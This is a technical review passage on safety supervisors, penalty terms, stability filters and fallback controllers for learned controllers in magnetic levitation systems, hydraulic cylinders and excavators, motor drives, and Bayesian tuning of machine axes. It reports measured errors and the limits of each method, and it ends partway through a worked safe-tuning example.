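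Hartmann and colleagues clipped every current command at 8,000 of the controller's internal units to protect the coils. They chose this value from observation because the hardware's true limits are undocumented, and Beckhoff's controller sometimes exceeds 8,000. The clip is a crude supervisor that acts on every command the machine receives, but it does not prevent the mover from touching the tile.

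The copy kept the mover in the air through 100 sudden jumps of the target, oscillations of up to 25.6 Hz and a payload of 325 g, but it has no formal guarantee of stability. It also kept control outside its training range, though less accurately. When the target yaw was 8°, the mover turned by as much as 12.8°. Turning 60% too far could cause a collision with other movers nearby, even if the mover stays stable.

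### Four limits as penalties

A copy also inherits its teacher's limits. For a given current, the lift from aligned coils is proportional to

cos ψ · sin(π sin ψ) / (π sin ψ)

where ψ is the yaw angle. It falls to 98% of its full value at 5°, 55% at 30° and 25% at 45°. Hartmann, Stranghöner and Neumann (2026), in *Magflow*, argue that the mover could turn further if the controller didn't depend on the simplified formula. Magflow is a simulator that calculates the forces between 20 magnets and about 130,000 short pieces of wire, and then trains a network without any recordings of Beckhoff's controller.

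Magflow trains its network with a differentiable simulator rather than RL, because random commands would crash an unstable mover almost at once and make trial and error slow. Training calculates how a small change in each command would have changed the errors over the following steps, up to 500 steps (125 ms) at a time, and adjusts the network to reduce those errors. The simulator varies the magnets' strength, the mover's mass, the sensor positions and other properties between runs so that the network tolerates differences between the simulation and the machine.

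Training minimises a cost summed over all time steps. Its main part is the squared position error in millimetres plus the squared orientation error in degrees. Another part discourages abrupt changes in current and force. Four penalties represent the limits. In the table, h is the distance in millimetres between the mover's lowest point and the tile, and I is a unit's current in amperes. The last column gives the position error that would add as much to the cost as the example.

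| Limit | Penalty per step | Example | Equivalent position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance of 0.5 mm | 10 / (1 + e^((h − 0.5)/0.2)) | Mover touches the tile: 9.2 | 3.0 mm |
| 33 A per coil unit | 500 × (I − 33)², only above 33 A | 33.1 A: 5 | 2.2 mm |
| No current in units the mover does not cover | 0.00005 × (I + I²) | 10 A: 0.0055 | 0.07 mm |
| Power the supply allows | 500 × (1 − √(allowed/commanded))² | 200 W when 140 W is allowed: 13 | 3.7 mm |

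The clearance penalty starts small, at 0.8 for a clearance of 1 mm, and cannot exceed 10. If avoiding contact would add more than about 3 mm of position error, touching the tile gives a lower total penalty. The current penalty is much steeper, reaching 500 at 34 A. It is zero below 33 A because penalizing all current would have made the controller reduce lift.

Coils far from the mover barely affect it, so even a tiny third penalty is enough to make training favor zero current in them. Without this penalty, training would not favor zero current there over 30 A.

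The fourth limit, on power, changes during operation. Hartmann and colleagues found that the supply allows 140 W continuously and up to 240 W briefly, and that the allowance shrinks as the hardware counts down to a shutdown. Beckhoff's instructions give higher figures for a tile, 240 W continuously and just under 400 W briefly, so a limit copied from them would have been too high for this set-up.

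### What the hardware still enforces

Magflow's four penalties, like any penalties, do not guarantee the behavior they encourage. The network trains only on conditions that the simulator produces, with ideal magnets and thin wires. More importantly, the penalties apply only during training, not when the network sets currents on the machine. A clamp at 33 A, like the clip on the imitating controller, would turn the second penalty into a hard limit with almost no extra computation.

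Power is the exception, because the hardware enforces that limit whatever the network outputs. If the commanded power is too high, the hardware scales all the currents down by the factor √(allowed/commanded). In the 200 W example, they drop to 84%. This protects the power supply but reduces the lift in the same proportion, which can endanger the mover. The simulator includes the same scaling, so training can account for its effect.

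Switching off the power alone does not make the system safe either. Beckhoff warns that movers can move uncontrollably after the controller enable or the supply voltage is removed, with a risk of crushed fingers and of splinters in the eyes. The magnets still attract each other and any nearby iron when the coils are off. Planar Motor, another maker of such systems, describes its products as "not fail-safe" in its *Safety* notes and leaves it to the machine builder to ensure a safe state. An orderly stop has to bring the mover to rest on the tile before cutting the power, and the controller has to work throughout the landing.

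### Results on the real tile

The Magflow controller ran on the real tile without further training. It turned Beckhoff's mover through a full 360° while moving it around a circle of 15 mm radius. The imitating controller lost control immediately in this test, as expected, since its training data stopped at about 5°. The Magflow controller also kept the mover hovering with a payload of 1.3 kg.

It was less accurate within the range that Beckhoff's controller supports. Hartmann and colleagues measured all three controllers with motion-capture cameras on the same 60-second trajectory. These are the root-mean-square errors, with a simulated run of the Magflow controller for comparison:

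| Controller | x | y | Height | Roll | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beckhoff's | 0.09 mm | 0.07 mm | 0.06 mm | 0.10° | 0.05° |
| Imitating network | 0.15 mm | 0.14 mm | 0.09 mm | 0.12° | 0.10° |
| Magflow network | 0.34 mm | 0.30 mm | 0.14 mm | 0.24° | 0.26° |
| Magflow network, in simulation | 0.31 mm | 0.24 mm | 0.15 mm | 0.19° | 0.22° |

The simulated and real position errors differ by at most 0.06 mm, so the simulator predicts typical accuracy well. However, the median speed in the test was only 33 mm/s on a system that can reach 2 m/s, and a one-minute average contains little information about rare failures.

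The earlier study reported that the imitating network, with an added correction, tracked x and y better than Beckhoff's controller, but it measured position using Beckhoff's own estimates. When cameras measured position instead, Beckhoff's controller was the most accurate on both axes. The two studies also used different trajectories, so the measurement method may not be the only reason their results differ. Still, a supervisor that relies on the same position estimate as the controller would share any errors in that estimate.

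Accuracy also affects clearance, mostly through tilt. Each corner of the mover is 77.5 mm from the centre along both sides, so a roll of 0.24° and a pitch of 0.25° (the Magflow controller's typical errors) can together lower a corner by 0.66 mm. With the height error of 0.14 mm, a mover that should fly at 1 mm would have a corner only 0.2 mm above the tile. The same calculation for Beckhoff's controller gives a clearance of about 0.7 mm. At the low heights needed for heavy loads, the Magflow controller would often let the mover come within 0.5 mm of the tile, which its training penalised.

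The team also trained controllers for a plain bar magnet, 100 mm long, for which no conventional controller exists on this system. One controller held the magnet in the air through a full turn about the vertical axis. Another rolled it through 360° about a horizontal axis, but the magnet occasionally touched the tile, violating the clearance limit on the real machine. Nothing in the set-up intervenes when this happens. Contact does little harm to a bare magnet in a laboratory, but it would be more serious for a mover carrying open vials.

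### Eight microseconds for a check

The controller runs at 4 kHz on one processor core, so it has 250 µs for each cycle. The network takes up to 242 µs of that, even after the team rewrote its arithmetic to use the processor's vector instructions, which made it eight times faster. If a single cycle overruns, the real-time system reports a fault.

The 242 µs maximum comes from a million test runs, but the mover goes through that many cycles in just over four minutes and 115 million in an eight-hour shift. Nobody has shown that every run in a shift stays below 250 µs.

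A smaller network would run faster. Hartmann and colleagues timed one with two layers instead of four at 137 µs, but found that shallower networks did not generalise well enough to levitate the mover robustly. A network with two layers of twice the width took 478 µs. For Magflow, they suggest using faster hardware to run larger networks, which would improve accuracy but use up the time saved.

A supervisor can easily compare 24 currents with a limit within 8 µs. Checking clearance takes longer because the supervisor needs the mover's position, and the network goes straight from sensor readings to currents without calculating one. Beckhoff's controller uses a separate neural network to calculate position. The supervisor would then have to predict the effect of the proposed currents, and Magflow is far too slow for this. During training, one simulated step of 250 µs takes 3 ms on a data-centre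 graphics processor, although that includes 16 movers at once and the calculation of the gradients. By comparison, safety filters on a robot arm with a 1 kHz loop have up to 1,000 µs for their calculations.

A supervisor could run on a second processor core, but Beckhoff already allows only one or two movers per core, so this would add considerable cost in a large factory. The supervisor would also receive each command only after the network had finished, and could probably not react until the next cycle. For clearance, this delay seems tolerable, since a mover sinking at 0.1 m/s travels 0.025 mm in 250 µs.

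It is harder to decide what the supervisor should do after rejecting a command. Beckhoff's controller is the natural fallback near 0° yaw, where it is also more accurate. But its normal range ends at 5°, and at 45° its aligned coils would produce a quarter of their usual lift. The bar magnet has no conventional controller to switch to. The motions that justify using Magflow therefore have no ready-made fallback, and someone would have to design and test a separate landing controller for them.

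### Trains and magnetic bearings

Learned controllers for maglev trains have a simpler task, since each magnet mainly has to keep one gap constant. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs to minimise a weighted sum of the squared gap error, the squared speed and the squared voltage. This sum sets no limit on the gap, so hitting the rail counts only as a large error. They tested the controllers in simulation and on data recorded on the Changsha line, but not on a running train. On the Changsha data, the learned controllers did better than the existing PID controller. Hu, Xu and colleagues at Tongji University added a strategy to avoid contact with the rail, but they designed it to speed up training.

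Zhu (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Nonlinear Control for Magnetic levitation Systems of Maglev Trains*, wrote the gap limits into the reward as a barrier. If h is the distance to a limit, each step loses

−log(βh / (1 + βh))

where β sets how close to the limit the term begins to matter. As h approaches zero, the loss grows without bound. No gain in comfort or energy can then make up for reaching the limit, whereas Magflow's clearance penalty stops at 10.

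A barrier in the reward still acts only during training. A filter could use the same kind of function to check each command, but Zhu's controller has no filter. The thesis proves that the gap never reaches its limits, assuming that the train starts strictly inside them and that training solves the optimisation exactly at each stage. A neural network only approximates that solution. In Zhu's simulation, the permitted gap is 6 to 16 mm and the train starts at 16 mm, where the barrier is infinite, so the proof does not cover the simulation.

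On hardware, the barrier-trained controller has levitated only small balls on a laboratory device, where a drop has few consequences. It brought a ball to the target gap in 0.6 s, compared with 2.5 s for PID, and coped with balls of 80, 100 and 150 g. The thesis also describes a test on a full-scale 750 kg train bogie, but with a different learned controller that had no barrier term and so no learned limit on the gap. That controller reached the target gap in 2.3 s, compared with 4.6 s for PID, although the chapter's conclusion gives 2 s and 6.2 s. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Maglev-Pentabot*, also used RL on real hardware, to levitate a magnetised ball of 0.8 g. These tests show that learned levitation works outside a simulator.

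Magnetic bearings, which hold the spinning rotors of compressors and vacuum pumps without contact, can be controlled more cautiously. In *A fast self-tuning method for PID parameters of AMBs* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the learned part only sets the three gains of a PID controller, which then calculates the current. This fast control loop stays conventional and needs very little computing time. Bad gains can still make the rotor unstable, so the reward penalizes rotor movement beyond the clearance to the touchdown bearings, which are backup mechanical bearings around the shaft.

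The method found gains for one axis in less than four minutes in most tests, and that axis then vibrated less than the three other axes, which used conventional gains. Jiang and colleagues describe no physical test rig, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a real rotor at speed. The touchdown bearings, which catch the rotor if the power fails, do not depend on the learned part.

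## A hydraulic cylinder: training on the test bench behind a stability filter

In the magnetic-bearing method, the learned part only set the gains of a conventional controller. In *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator*, Maitan, Toschi and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a hydraulic cylinder and trained the policy on the real hardware. During training, a filter corrected the valve command whenever the force was about to drift away from its target.

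### Why force is hard to control with oil

A hydraulic cylinder contains a piston with oil on both sides. A servo valve lets oil from a pump into one chamber and out of the other, and the pressure difference pushes the piston. The valve's current sets the flow of oil, which determines the force only indirectly. The force rises as long as oil enters faster than the moving piston makes room for it.

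Oil is so stiff that small errors in flow can cause large errors in force. *Construction of an Impedance Control Test Bench* (Vergamini, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) describes a bench that the same group, at the University of São Paulo, built with this type of cylinder. Its oil shrinks by only 0.75% for every 10 MPa (100 bar) of pressure. The cylinder has a piston area of 2 cm² and a stroke of 80 mm. With the valve closed, pushing the piston 0.01 mm from mid-stroke changes the force by about 100 N. The right valve command depends on what the piston is pressing against. Opening the valve to 1% of its rated flow for 10 ms adds roughly 900 N against something rigid, but less than 2 N against the 20,000 N/m spring that Maitan and colleagues used.

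According to *On the Limitations of Force Tracking Control for Hydraulic Servosystems*, simple controllers can hold a constant force or follow a changing position, but most cannot follow a changing force because of the load's own motion. A mass on a spring swings widely when pushed at its natural frequency, even gently. Near that frequency, most of the valve's flow goes into keeping up with the piston, leaving little to build pressure.

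Random commands are dangerous on such a machine. At the bench's supply pressure of 16 MPa, the piston can push with 3,200 N, the weight of about 330 kg. At the valve's rated flow, it moves at about 0.8 m/s and crosses its whole stroke in a tenth of a second, during which a 100 Hz policy can send only ten commands. The spring would not stop it, because it pushes back with only 1,600 N even when compressed by 80 mm.

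### A policy that sets two gains

The physics of the cylinder gives the rate of change of the force as

f′ = h + g·u

where u is the valve current, h is the effect of the piston's own speed, and g is the strength of the valve's effect, which varies with the pressures and the piston's position. The conventional controller inverts this formula. With r for the target force and e for the error, it sets

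u = (r′ + Kp·e + Ki·∫e − h) / g

If h and g were exact, the error would obey e′ = −Kp·e − Ki·∫e. The error would shrink to about a third in 11 ms with Kp = 90 and in 67 ms with Kp = 15. In reality, the oil's stiffness varies and the formula leaves out friction and leakage, so the result depends heavily on the choice of Kp and Ki.

Maitan and colleagues needed a better model than this formula for training in simulation. They ran the bench with a stable controller and random target forces, and fitted a small neural network to the recordings. The network predicts the next time step from the valve current and eight measured quantities (two forces, their rates of change, two pressures, and the piston's position and speed). Training it to predict only one step gave inaccurate results, so they fed its predictions back in as inputs and trained it to reduce the error accumulated over 70 steps. On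 normalised data, the model's error in the cylinder force was 0.0006, compared with 0.57 for the formula.

They then trained a policy in this simulation with soft actor-critic (SAC). Like DDPG, SAC trains a critic and an actor, but it also rewards the actor for keeping its commands varied, so that it keeps exploring. The reward penalises the squared error and, to discourage chatter, the squared rate of change of the error.

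The policy can add between 0 and 75 to a basic Kp of 15, and between 0 and 10 to a basic Ki of 5. In the ideal error equation, every fixed pair of gains in this range is stable, so even a random policy is much less dangerous than random valve currents. The conventional loop also keeps running between updates. If the policy's computer froze, the loop would presumably carry on with the last gains, whereas a frozen valve current would keep the piston moving. However, the policy can never do more than a conventional controller with changing gains, and gains that change abruptly can still shake the cylinder.

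### Contraction

A system is contracting if neighbouring trajectories approach each other exponentially. A simple example is x′ = −x + r(t). If two copies start at different points and receive the same input r, their difference d obeys d′ = −d, whatever r does. Both copies forget where they started. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) calls this incremental exponential stability. If x_r is the trajectory that the machine should follow, contraction guarantees

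‖x(t) − x_r(t)‖ ≤ C·e^(−λt)·‖x(0) − x_r(0)‖

where λ is the rate of convergence and C, which is at least 1, allows the gap to grow at first. Such growth is common, for example when a difference in pressure turns into a difference in force. Contraction theory therefore measures distance with a matrix M, the contraction metric, which gives different weights to different quantities and may vary with the state. For a small difference δ between two trajectories, the squared distance is V = δᵀMδ, and the system contracts if

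V′ ≤ −2λV

To test this, one needs to know how small changes spread through the machine. The matrix A describes the effect of a small change of state on the state's rate of change, B the effect of a small change of valve current, and K the controller's response to a small change of state. The condition becomes

δᵀ(M′ + M(A + BK) + (A + BK)ᵀM + 2λM)δ ≤ 0

When the left side, call it S, is positive, the filter adds a correction Δu to the valve current. It chooses the smallest one that satisfies

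2δᵀMB·Δu ≤ −S

This is a small quadratic program (QP), an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. With a single valve it needs no solver, because the correction is zero if S ≤ 0 and −S/(2δᵀMB) otherwise.

Maitan and colleagues set λ to 0.1 per second, which only requires the error to halve every seven seconds. Even the slowest controller the policy can choose should reduce the error about 150 times faster. The filter therefore stays idle unless the error is about to grow or has almost stopped shrinking.

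They also simplified δ, which should have eight components, by setting all of them to zero except the force error. The filter therefore does not check whether the pressures or the piston speed converge. S is then proportional to the squared error and 2δᵀMB to the error, so the correction is proportional to the error, and the filter acts as an extra proportional gain that switches on when the other gains are failing.

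A contracting controller makes the force converge to its target, while a control barrier function keeps the state inside a set. A barrier function with a limit of 500 N would allow a force that swings between 250 and 350 N forever, and a contracting controller with a target of 3,000 N would converge to 3,000 N even if that broke the part it was pressing on. Maitan and colleagues chose contraction because the target force and the gains change constantly during training, so an instability shows up as a failure to follow the target. That suits force tracking, but their condition puts no limit on force, pressure or piston travel.

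### Forty-eight minutes of training

The force loop runs at 1,000 Hz on a dSpace MicroLabBox, an industrial controller that also stores the filter's networks. An ordinary PC trains the policy and sends new gain corrections over a serial link 100 times a second. Training began with the policy from simulation and lasted 160 episodes of 1,800 steps. If each step is one policy update, training took 288,000 updates, or 48 minutes. The targets were sine waves with amplitudes of 200 to 300 N and frequencies of 0.5 to 2 Hz.

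Afterwards, Maitan and colleagues compared this policy with the one trained only in simulation and with a controller whose gains stayed at 90 and 15. These are the root-mean-square force errors for a sine wave of 300 N:

| Target frequency | Policy trained on the bench | Policy trained only in simulation | Fixed gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Hz | 5.5 N | 5.3 N | 3.3 N |
| 1 Hz | 6.0 N | 6.8 N | 6.3 N |
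| 1.5 Hz | 8.7 N | 10.2 N | 9.7 N |
| 2 Hz | 11.3 N | 13.0 N | 13.0 N |

The bench-trained policy beat the fixed gains by 6% at 1 Hz and 13% at 2 Hz, but its error was 69% larger than theirs at 0.5 Hz. The fixed gains are the highest that the policy is allowed to choose, so it could have matched them by always choosing its maximum. The reward may explain why it did worse at 0.5 Hz. With fixed gains, the squared error at 2 Hz is 16 times that at 0.5 Hz, so reducing the error on fast targets earns far more reward.

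Training on the bench helped, since the simulation-trained policy was worse at every frequency except the lowest, even though the model was accurate. But the table gives one figure for each case and no measure of the spread between runs, so a difference of 0.3 N at 1 Hz may not mean much. Maitan and colleagues also acknowledge that their baseline is a simple controller, and they leave comparisons with more robust ones to future work.

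### Where the filter reached its limits

Before training, the team tested the filter on deliberately bad controllers, with Kp chosen at random between −40 and 40 and Ki between −5 and 5. A negative Kp pushes the force away from its target. The filter kept the force under control, whereas the system became unstable without it. The average correction was 0.3% of the maximum valve output, which was enough because the hydraulic system turns tiny currents into large forces. With the stable gains of Kp = 90 and Ki = 15, the filter made almost no correction.

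The filter failed when Kp exceeded 100. Maitan and colleagues suggest that the metric's training data had too little noise, or that the system became too fast for a filter running at 100 Hz. Under the ideal error equation, an error at Kp = 100 changes by a factor of almost three within one 10 ms filter update, which supports the second explanation. They then cut the range of gains to the one described above.

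That cut probably did more for safety than the filter. It limited the policy to positive gains no higher than a pair the team knew to be stable, and the filter hardly acts at that pair. It also ruled out the wild gains on which the filter had proved effective. Maitan and colleagues do report much less oscillation and chatter than in training without the filter, but they give no figures for the difference.

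The filter also did not always satisfy its own condition. In the unstable test, 74.75% of steps broke the condition before filtering and 37.5% did afterwards. The paper describes its figures as the percentage of steps on which the condition "was verified", but that would mean the stable controller failed on almost every step, so they make sense only as the share of steps that broke the condition.

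A correct solution of the QP should leave no violations unless the valve reaches its limit. The share of violations fell by half in the stable test too, from 0.14% to 0.07%, which hints at rounding error. The smallest sufficient correction brings the left side of the condition to exactly zero, so rounding could determine whether a corrected step counts as a violation. If so, the remaining violations are tiny, and a small safety margin in the inequality would remove most of them. The average value after filtering was negative, which fits this explanation but does not rule out a few large violations.

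### What a learned certificate can certify

The metric M comes from a neural network rather than from the physics of the cylinder. Maitan and colleagues trained the network on simulated runs that they had labelled stable or unstable. Training pushed the left side of the contraction condition below zero on the stable runs and above zero on the unstable ones. The calculations were so slow that the network went through the data only three times.

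The simulator was a neural network trained on data from a stable controller, so the unstable runs included conditions outside its training data. The metric therefore had to learn to recognize instability from the least reliable part of the simulation.

A small training loss shows only that the condition roughly holds at the sampled states. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) explains how to prove that it also holds between them, by evaluating the left side of the condition on a grid. If the largest eigenvalue of the left side changes by at most L per unit of distance, and no state is further than τ from a grid point, then an eigenvalue below −Lτ at every grid point proves that the condition holds everywhere on the domain. With 100 points per axis, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10,000 evaluations, and the cylinder, with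 eight, would need 10¹⁶.

Such a proof would still apply only to the model. Preciado shows that it carries over to the real machine if

η > μ·δ₀ + 2b·δ₁

η is the margin by which the condition holds on the model, δ₀ is the largest error in the model's predicted rate of change, and δ₁ is the largest error in the model's slopes, which describe how that rate responds to small changes of state. The constant b bounds the size of M, and μ measures how quickly M varies from state to state. If M is constant, μ is zero and the first term disappears.

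The second term is harder to control, because accurate predictions do not imply accurate slopes. An error of 0.001·sin(1000x) is never larger than 0.001, but its slope reaches 1. The cylinder model has a very small prediction error. However, the filter depends on the matrices A and B, which are slopes, so the low error is weaker evidence for the filter than it appears.

Researchers have proved the contraction condition for some neural controllers, but on much smaller problems. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems (2025)* reports the first verified neural metrics for a pendulum with a neural controller. Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, also worked with a pendulum. He divided its states into boxes and calculated guaranteed bounds on the networks' outputs throughout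 each box. If the bounds are too loose to prove the condition, smaller boxes tighten them but require more calculation.

Preciado points out that even a proven metric's guarantee holds only while the trajectories stay in the region where the condition has been verified. Something else has to keep them there, and the cylinder's filter has no limit that does this. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) treats barrier functions and contraction metrics as separate types of certificate, and a complete supervisor for a cylinder would probably need both.

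The cylinder's metric comes without a proof, so it is only a learned estimate of when the force is about to run away. The tests with random gains show that the estimate is useful, but they guarantee nothing about gains, loads or noise they did not cover. *Contraction Actor-Critic* (2025) uses a learned metric at an earlier stage, to guide the training of a path-following policy, and tests the result on real robots. It also starts from a pretrained model of the dynamics, so errors in that model can affect the metric.

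### Excavators and other heavy machines

Researchers have also trained controllers directly on larger hydraulic machines, with simpler protection. In *Precision at Speed*, Canales, Nan and colleagues (2026) trained a controller from scratch on an 11.5-tonne Menzi Muck excavator, without a simulator or demonstrations. The controller positioned the arm in free air, so it did not have to track force.

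The learned part is a model of the machine. Every 40 ms, a planner uses it to simulate thousands of possible command sequences over the next 1.2 seconds, and the machine executes the first command of the plan. To collect data for the first model, the team moved the joints for two minutes with random but bounded waves of valve current. A barrier removed any part of a command that would have pushed a joint out of its permitted range. The team first limited the planner's commands to half of the valve's range, then raised the limit by a tenth in each episode. Each episode had ten six-second movements, so the planner had the full range after roughly seven minutes.

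This protection requires no certificate, but it relies on the early model being good enough by the time the limit rises. The paper gives no formula for the joint barrier, so it is unclear whether the barrier allows for the distance a moving arm needs to stop.

After 20 minutes, the arm was about as accurate for its speed as excavators with earlier learned controllers, two of which had needed 100 and 150 minutes of machine data. After 40 minutes, its mean distance from the planned path was below 1 cm. The largest deviations were 4 to 5.5 cm, and they matter more than the mean when the arm is next to a wall or a person. In the fastest test, the tip of the arm reached 1.8 m/s, a speed at which it moves 7 cm between commands.

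In one test, a large reward for progress outweighed the penalty for leaving the path, and the excavator cut corners. Canales and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward for progress by a factor that falls towards zero as the error grows. Without this factor, a hundredfold increase in the reward for progress causes a tenfold increase in the error at which moving faster no longer raises the total reward. With it, that error grows very slowly. The reward still only discourages large errors, though, and the paper leaves explicit safety constraints, obstacles and contact with soil to future work.

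A mine may not allow random movement of its machines. In *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints*, Leiva, Canales and colleagues (2026) worked on rock breakers, hydraulic arms with a hammer that break rocks too big to fall through a steel grate. They recorded 68 minutes of a person operating a mini-excavator by remote control, fitted a model to the recordings and trained a policy entirely in that model. The policy can only choose from a fixed set of commands for each joint, an interface some mines already use for remote operation.

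On the real machine, without any adjustment, the policy brought the hammer to within 12 cm and about 5° of its target. Leiva and colleagues consider this sufficient for breaking rocks, although the chisel is only 4 cm wide. The approach avoids exploration on the machine, but the policy can be unreliable in places where the operator never moved the arm.

Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, used a fallback controller on a wheeled robot (listed as both 6,000 kg and 4,836 kg) with hydraulic wheel motors. They collected training data by slowly raising the motor commands to their maximum in a safe area under human supervision. The network converts a target wheel speed into a speed for the electric motor that drives the hydraulic pump. It does not receive the measured wheel speed, so it cannot correct for a slope or soft ground.

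A monitor compares the speed error with a bound that starts wide and narrows over time. If the error crosses the bound, a robust adaptive controller, which does use the measured speed, takes over for the rest of the session. Hobbs and colleagues' term for this kind of switch is "latched". If the error then crosses a second bound, the machine shuts down. The stability proof covers the fallback controller as long as the motors can compensate for the disturbance.

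This supervisor checks only the result, so it needs neither a model of the machine nor a certificate for the network, but it can act only after the error has grown. That may be acceptable for a slow vehicle, but the force from a cylinder pressed against something rigid can rise by hundreds of newtons in 10 ms.

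## Motor drives, machine axes and cooling circuits: learning while the machine runs

The current in an electric motor can rise even faster than the force in a blocked cylinder, so a supervisor for a learning motor controller has to check every command within microseconds. A positioning axis or a cooling circuit leaves more time, so the supervisor can check a test movement as a whole, or a setting that stays unchanged for minutes.

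### A motor that learns torque control in ten minutes

In *Direct Torque Control of Permanent Magnet Synchronous Motor Drives*, Schenke (2026) trained policies on a real motor at Paderborn University in Germany. The motor has permanent magnets on its rotor and three windings around the rotor. An inverter connects each winding to the positive or negative side of a 50 V supply, which gives eight combinations. Six push the current in different directions, and the other two apply no voltage. Every 50 µs, the policy picks one of the eight based on the measured currents, speed and rotor angle, and the torque the motor should produce. Schenke, Haucke-Korber and Wallscheid first published this version of the controller in 2023.

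The motor can carry 13 A continuously, and the test bench shuts down at 16 A. With the motor's inductance of 1.44 mH, a single command can change the current by about 1.2 A at standstill, so three bad commands in a row can take it from 13 A to 16 A. No conventional current loop runs beneath the policy to correct them.

The supervisor, which Schenke calls a safeguard, therefore examines all eight combinations in every cycle. It predicts their effects with a linear model:

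next current = A × present current + B × voltage + e

The current and the voltage each have two components, one along the rotor's magnets and one at right angles to them. After every cycle, an algorithm called recursive least squares adjusts A, B and e to fit the latest measurements, so nobody has to enter the motor's resistance or inductance. The algorithm gives little weight to measurements older than about half a second. Because the computation takes a whole cycle, the supervisor first predicts the current when its decision takes effect, and then the current each combination would produce.

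A combination is allowed only if the predicted current does not exceed 13 A and the inverter can then hold the motor at that current with the roughly 32 V it has on average. The spinning magnets also induce a voltage, which by the motor's data reaches 33 V at 700 revolutions a minute. At that speed the inverter cannot hold the current even at zero, so zero current is outside the safe set although it is well within the 13 A limit.

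If the policy's choice fails, the supervisor takes the passing combination that the policy rates highest, or a random passing one while exploring. Measurement noise can make every combination fail, in which case the supervisor takes the one with the smallest predicted current.

The training data keep the policy's forbidden choice and attach a penalty to it, much as Li and colleagues did for the suspension. Schenke's penalty, however, is graded by the reason for the rejection. It is largest if the supervisor predicted more than 16 A, smaller for 13 to 16 A, and smallest if only the voltage test failed. The recorded outcome is the one the replacement command produced, so the training algorithm treats the supervisor as part of the machine.

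### Where the training runs, and what it achieved

The policy and the supervisor run on a laboratory system for prototyping controllers, which has a programmable chip that evaluates the neural network. Training runs in Python on an ordinary workstation, which receives the measurements over a network connection and returns new weights. A training step takes 10 ms on average, or about 200 control cycles, and the slowest took 1.3 s. The controller keeps using the old weights until new ones arrive, so a slow step delays learning but not the check on the electrical current.

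In a second version, the policy outputs a continuous voltage, which the inverter produces by switching several times within each cycle. The supervisor can no longer try every command, so it solves a quadratic program to find the allowed voltage closest to the policy's. It replaces the curved boundary of the current limit with 12 straight lines, because fast solvers need linear limits. If noise leaves no voltage that satisfies all the limits, the program may exceed them by the smallest possible amount, so it always returns a command.

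Schenke first fed the supervisor random commands, and the current went only slightly beyond 13 A. He then trained ten policies for each version from random weights, each policy for ten minutes, while the torque target and the speed kept changing. The bench did not have to shut down in any test.

| | Eight combinations | Continuous voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Control cycle | 50 µs | 100 µs |
| Longest computation in a cycle | 39 µs | 90 µs |
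| Average error in each component of the predicted current | 0.27 to 0.43 A | 0.04 to 0.05 A |
| Largest error in one component | 2.5 A | 1.8 A |
| Response to a sudden torque demand | about 5 ms | 2.2 ms |

The prediction errors have to fit within the 3 A between the two current limits. An error of 2.5 A in one component does, but the largest error in the other component was 2.1 A. If both had occurred in the same cycle while the motor was at 13 A, the combined error of 3.3 A could have triggered a shutdown. Schenke notes that the large errors in the continuous version seem to occur at lower currents, where they are harmless.

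The control is less impressive than the safety record. Schenke concedes that the policies perform worse than conventional controllers, though he did not measure the difference. Both versions send a current through the motor that produces no torque in this type of machine and heats it, even at low speeds, where the current has no use. Schenke suspects the cause is short training, constantly changing torque targets or vibration in the drive train. The torque also falls slightly short of its target when the machine drives a load. The ten-minute figure excludes an earlier search for good training settings.

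The method needs the two current limits, which are on the motor's nameplate or in its data sheet, and a torque sensor during training. Its main assumption is that the motor's behaviour changes slowly enough for the model to keep up. In motors that run close to magnetic saturation, the inductance depends strongly on the current, and Schenke warns that it may change faster than the algorithm can track. The supervisor would then keep approving commands based on an outdated model, and the only remaining safeguard would be the shutdown at 16 A, which doesn't depend on predictions.

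The group has also tried to avoid training on each motor. Schenke, Jakobeit, Schenke and Wallscheid (2026) trained a torque controller in simulation that adapts to different motors, then tested it on hardware. In 2025, Haucke-Korber and colleagues applied the learning method to a motor whose rotor has a winding instead of magnets, but they have not yet added a safeguard.

### A machine axis that tries new gains within error bars

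The nested control loops on most factory axes work well with the right gains, so they do not need a neural network. Higher gains make the axis follow its target more closely, but gains that are too high make it vibrate. Finding good gains requires trials on the machine, and according to *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024), a single trial can take minutes and stress the hardware.

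Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of trials needed by using a statistical model of earlier trials to choose the next one. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reviews ten years of this work. König, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization*, used a version that also avoids unsafe trials. They tuned the position gain, the speed gain and a time constant of the speed loop on a motorised rotary axis to minimise the average position error over a movement. They also set limits on the largest position error and on vibration in the motor's torque.

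The statistical model is a Gaussian process. For any setting, it gives an estimate and a standard deviation, which is small near settings the axis has tried and large far from them. König and colleagues add three standard deviations to the estimate to get a pessimistic value, and the axis may try a setting only if this value stays within the limit.

Suppose an engineer tunes a single gain and the vibration must not exceed 10 units. Before any trial, the model predicts 4 units at every gain, with a standard deviation of 3. The pessimistic value, three standard deviations above the prediction, is 4 + 3 × 3 = 13, so no gain passes. The engineer has to supply a first gain known to be safe, say a gain of 15, and measures 4 units of vibration in a trial at that gain.

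How far this result reaches depends on a length scale, which states how quickly vibration can change as the gain changes. With a length scale of 10, the standard deviation at a distance d from the first trial becomes

3 × √(1 − e^(−d²/100))

At a gain of 22 this is 1.87, and the pessimistic value is 9.6, so the axis may try it. Suppose that trial measures 6 units. The model then changes as follows:

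| Gain | Estimate after first trial | Pessimistic value | Estimate after second trial | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4.0 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 27 | 4.0 | 11.9 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
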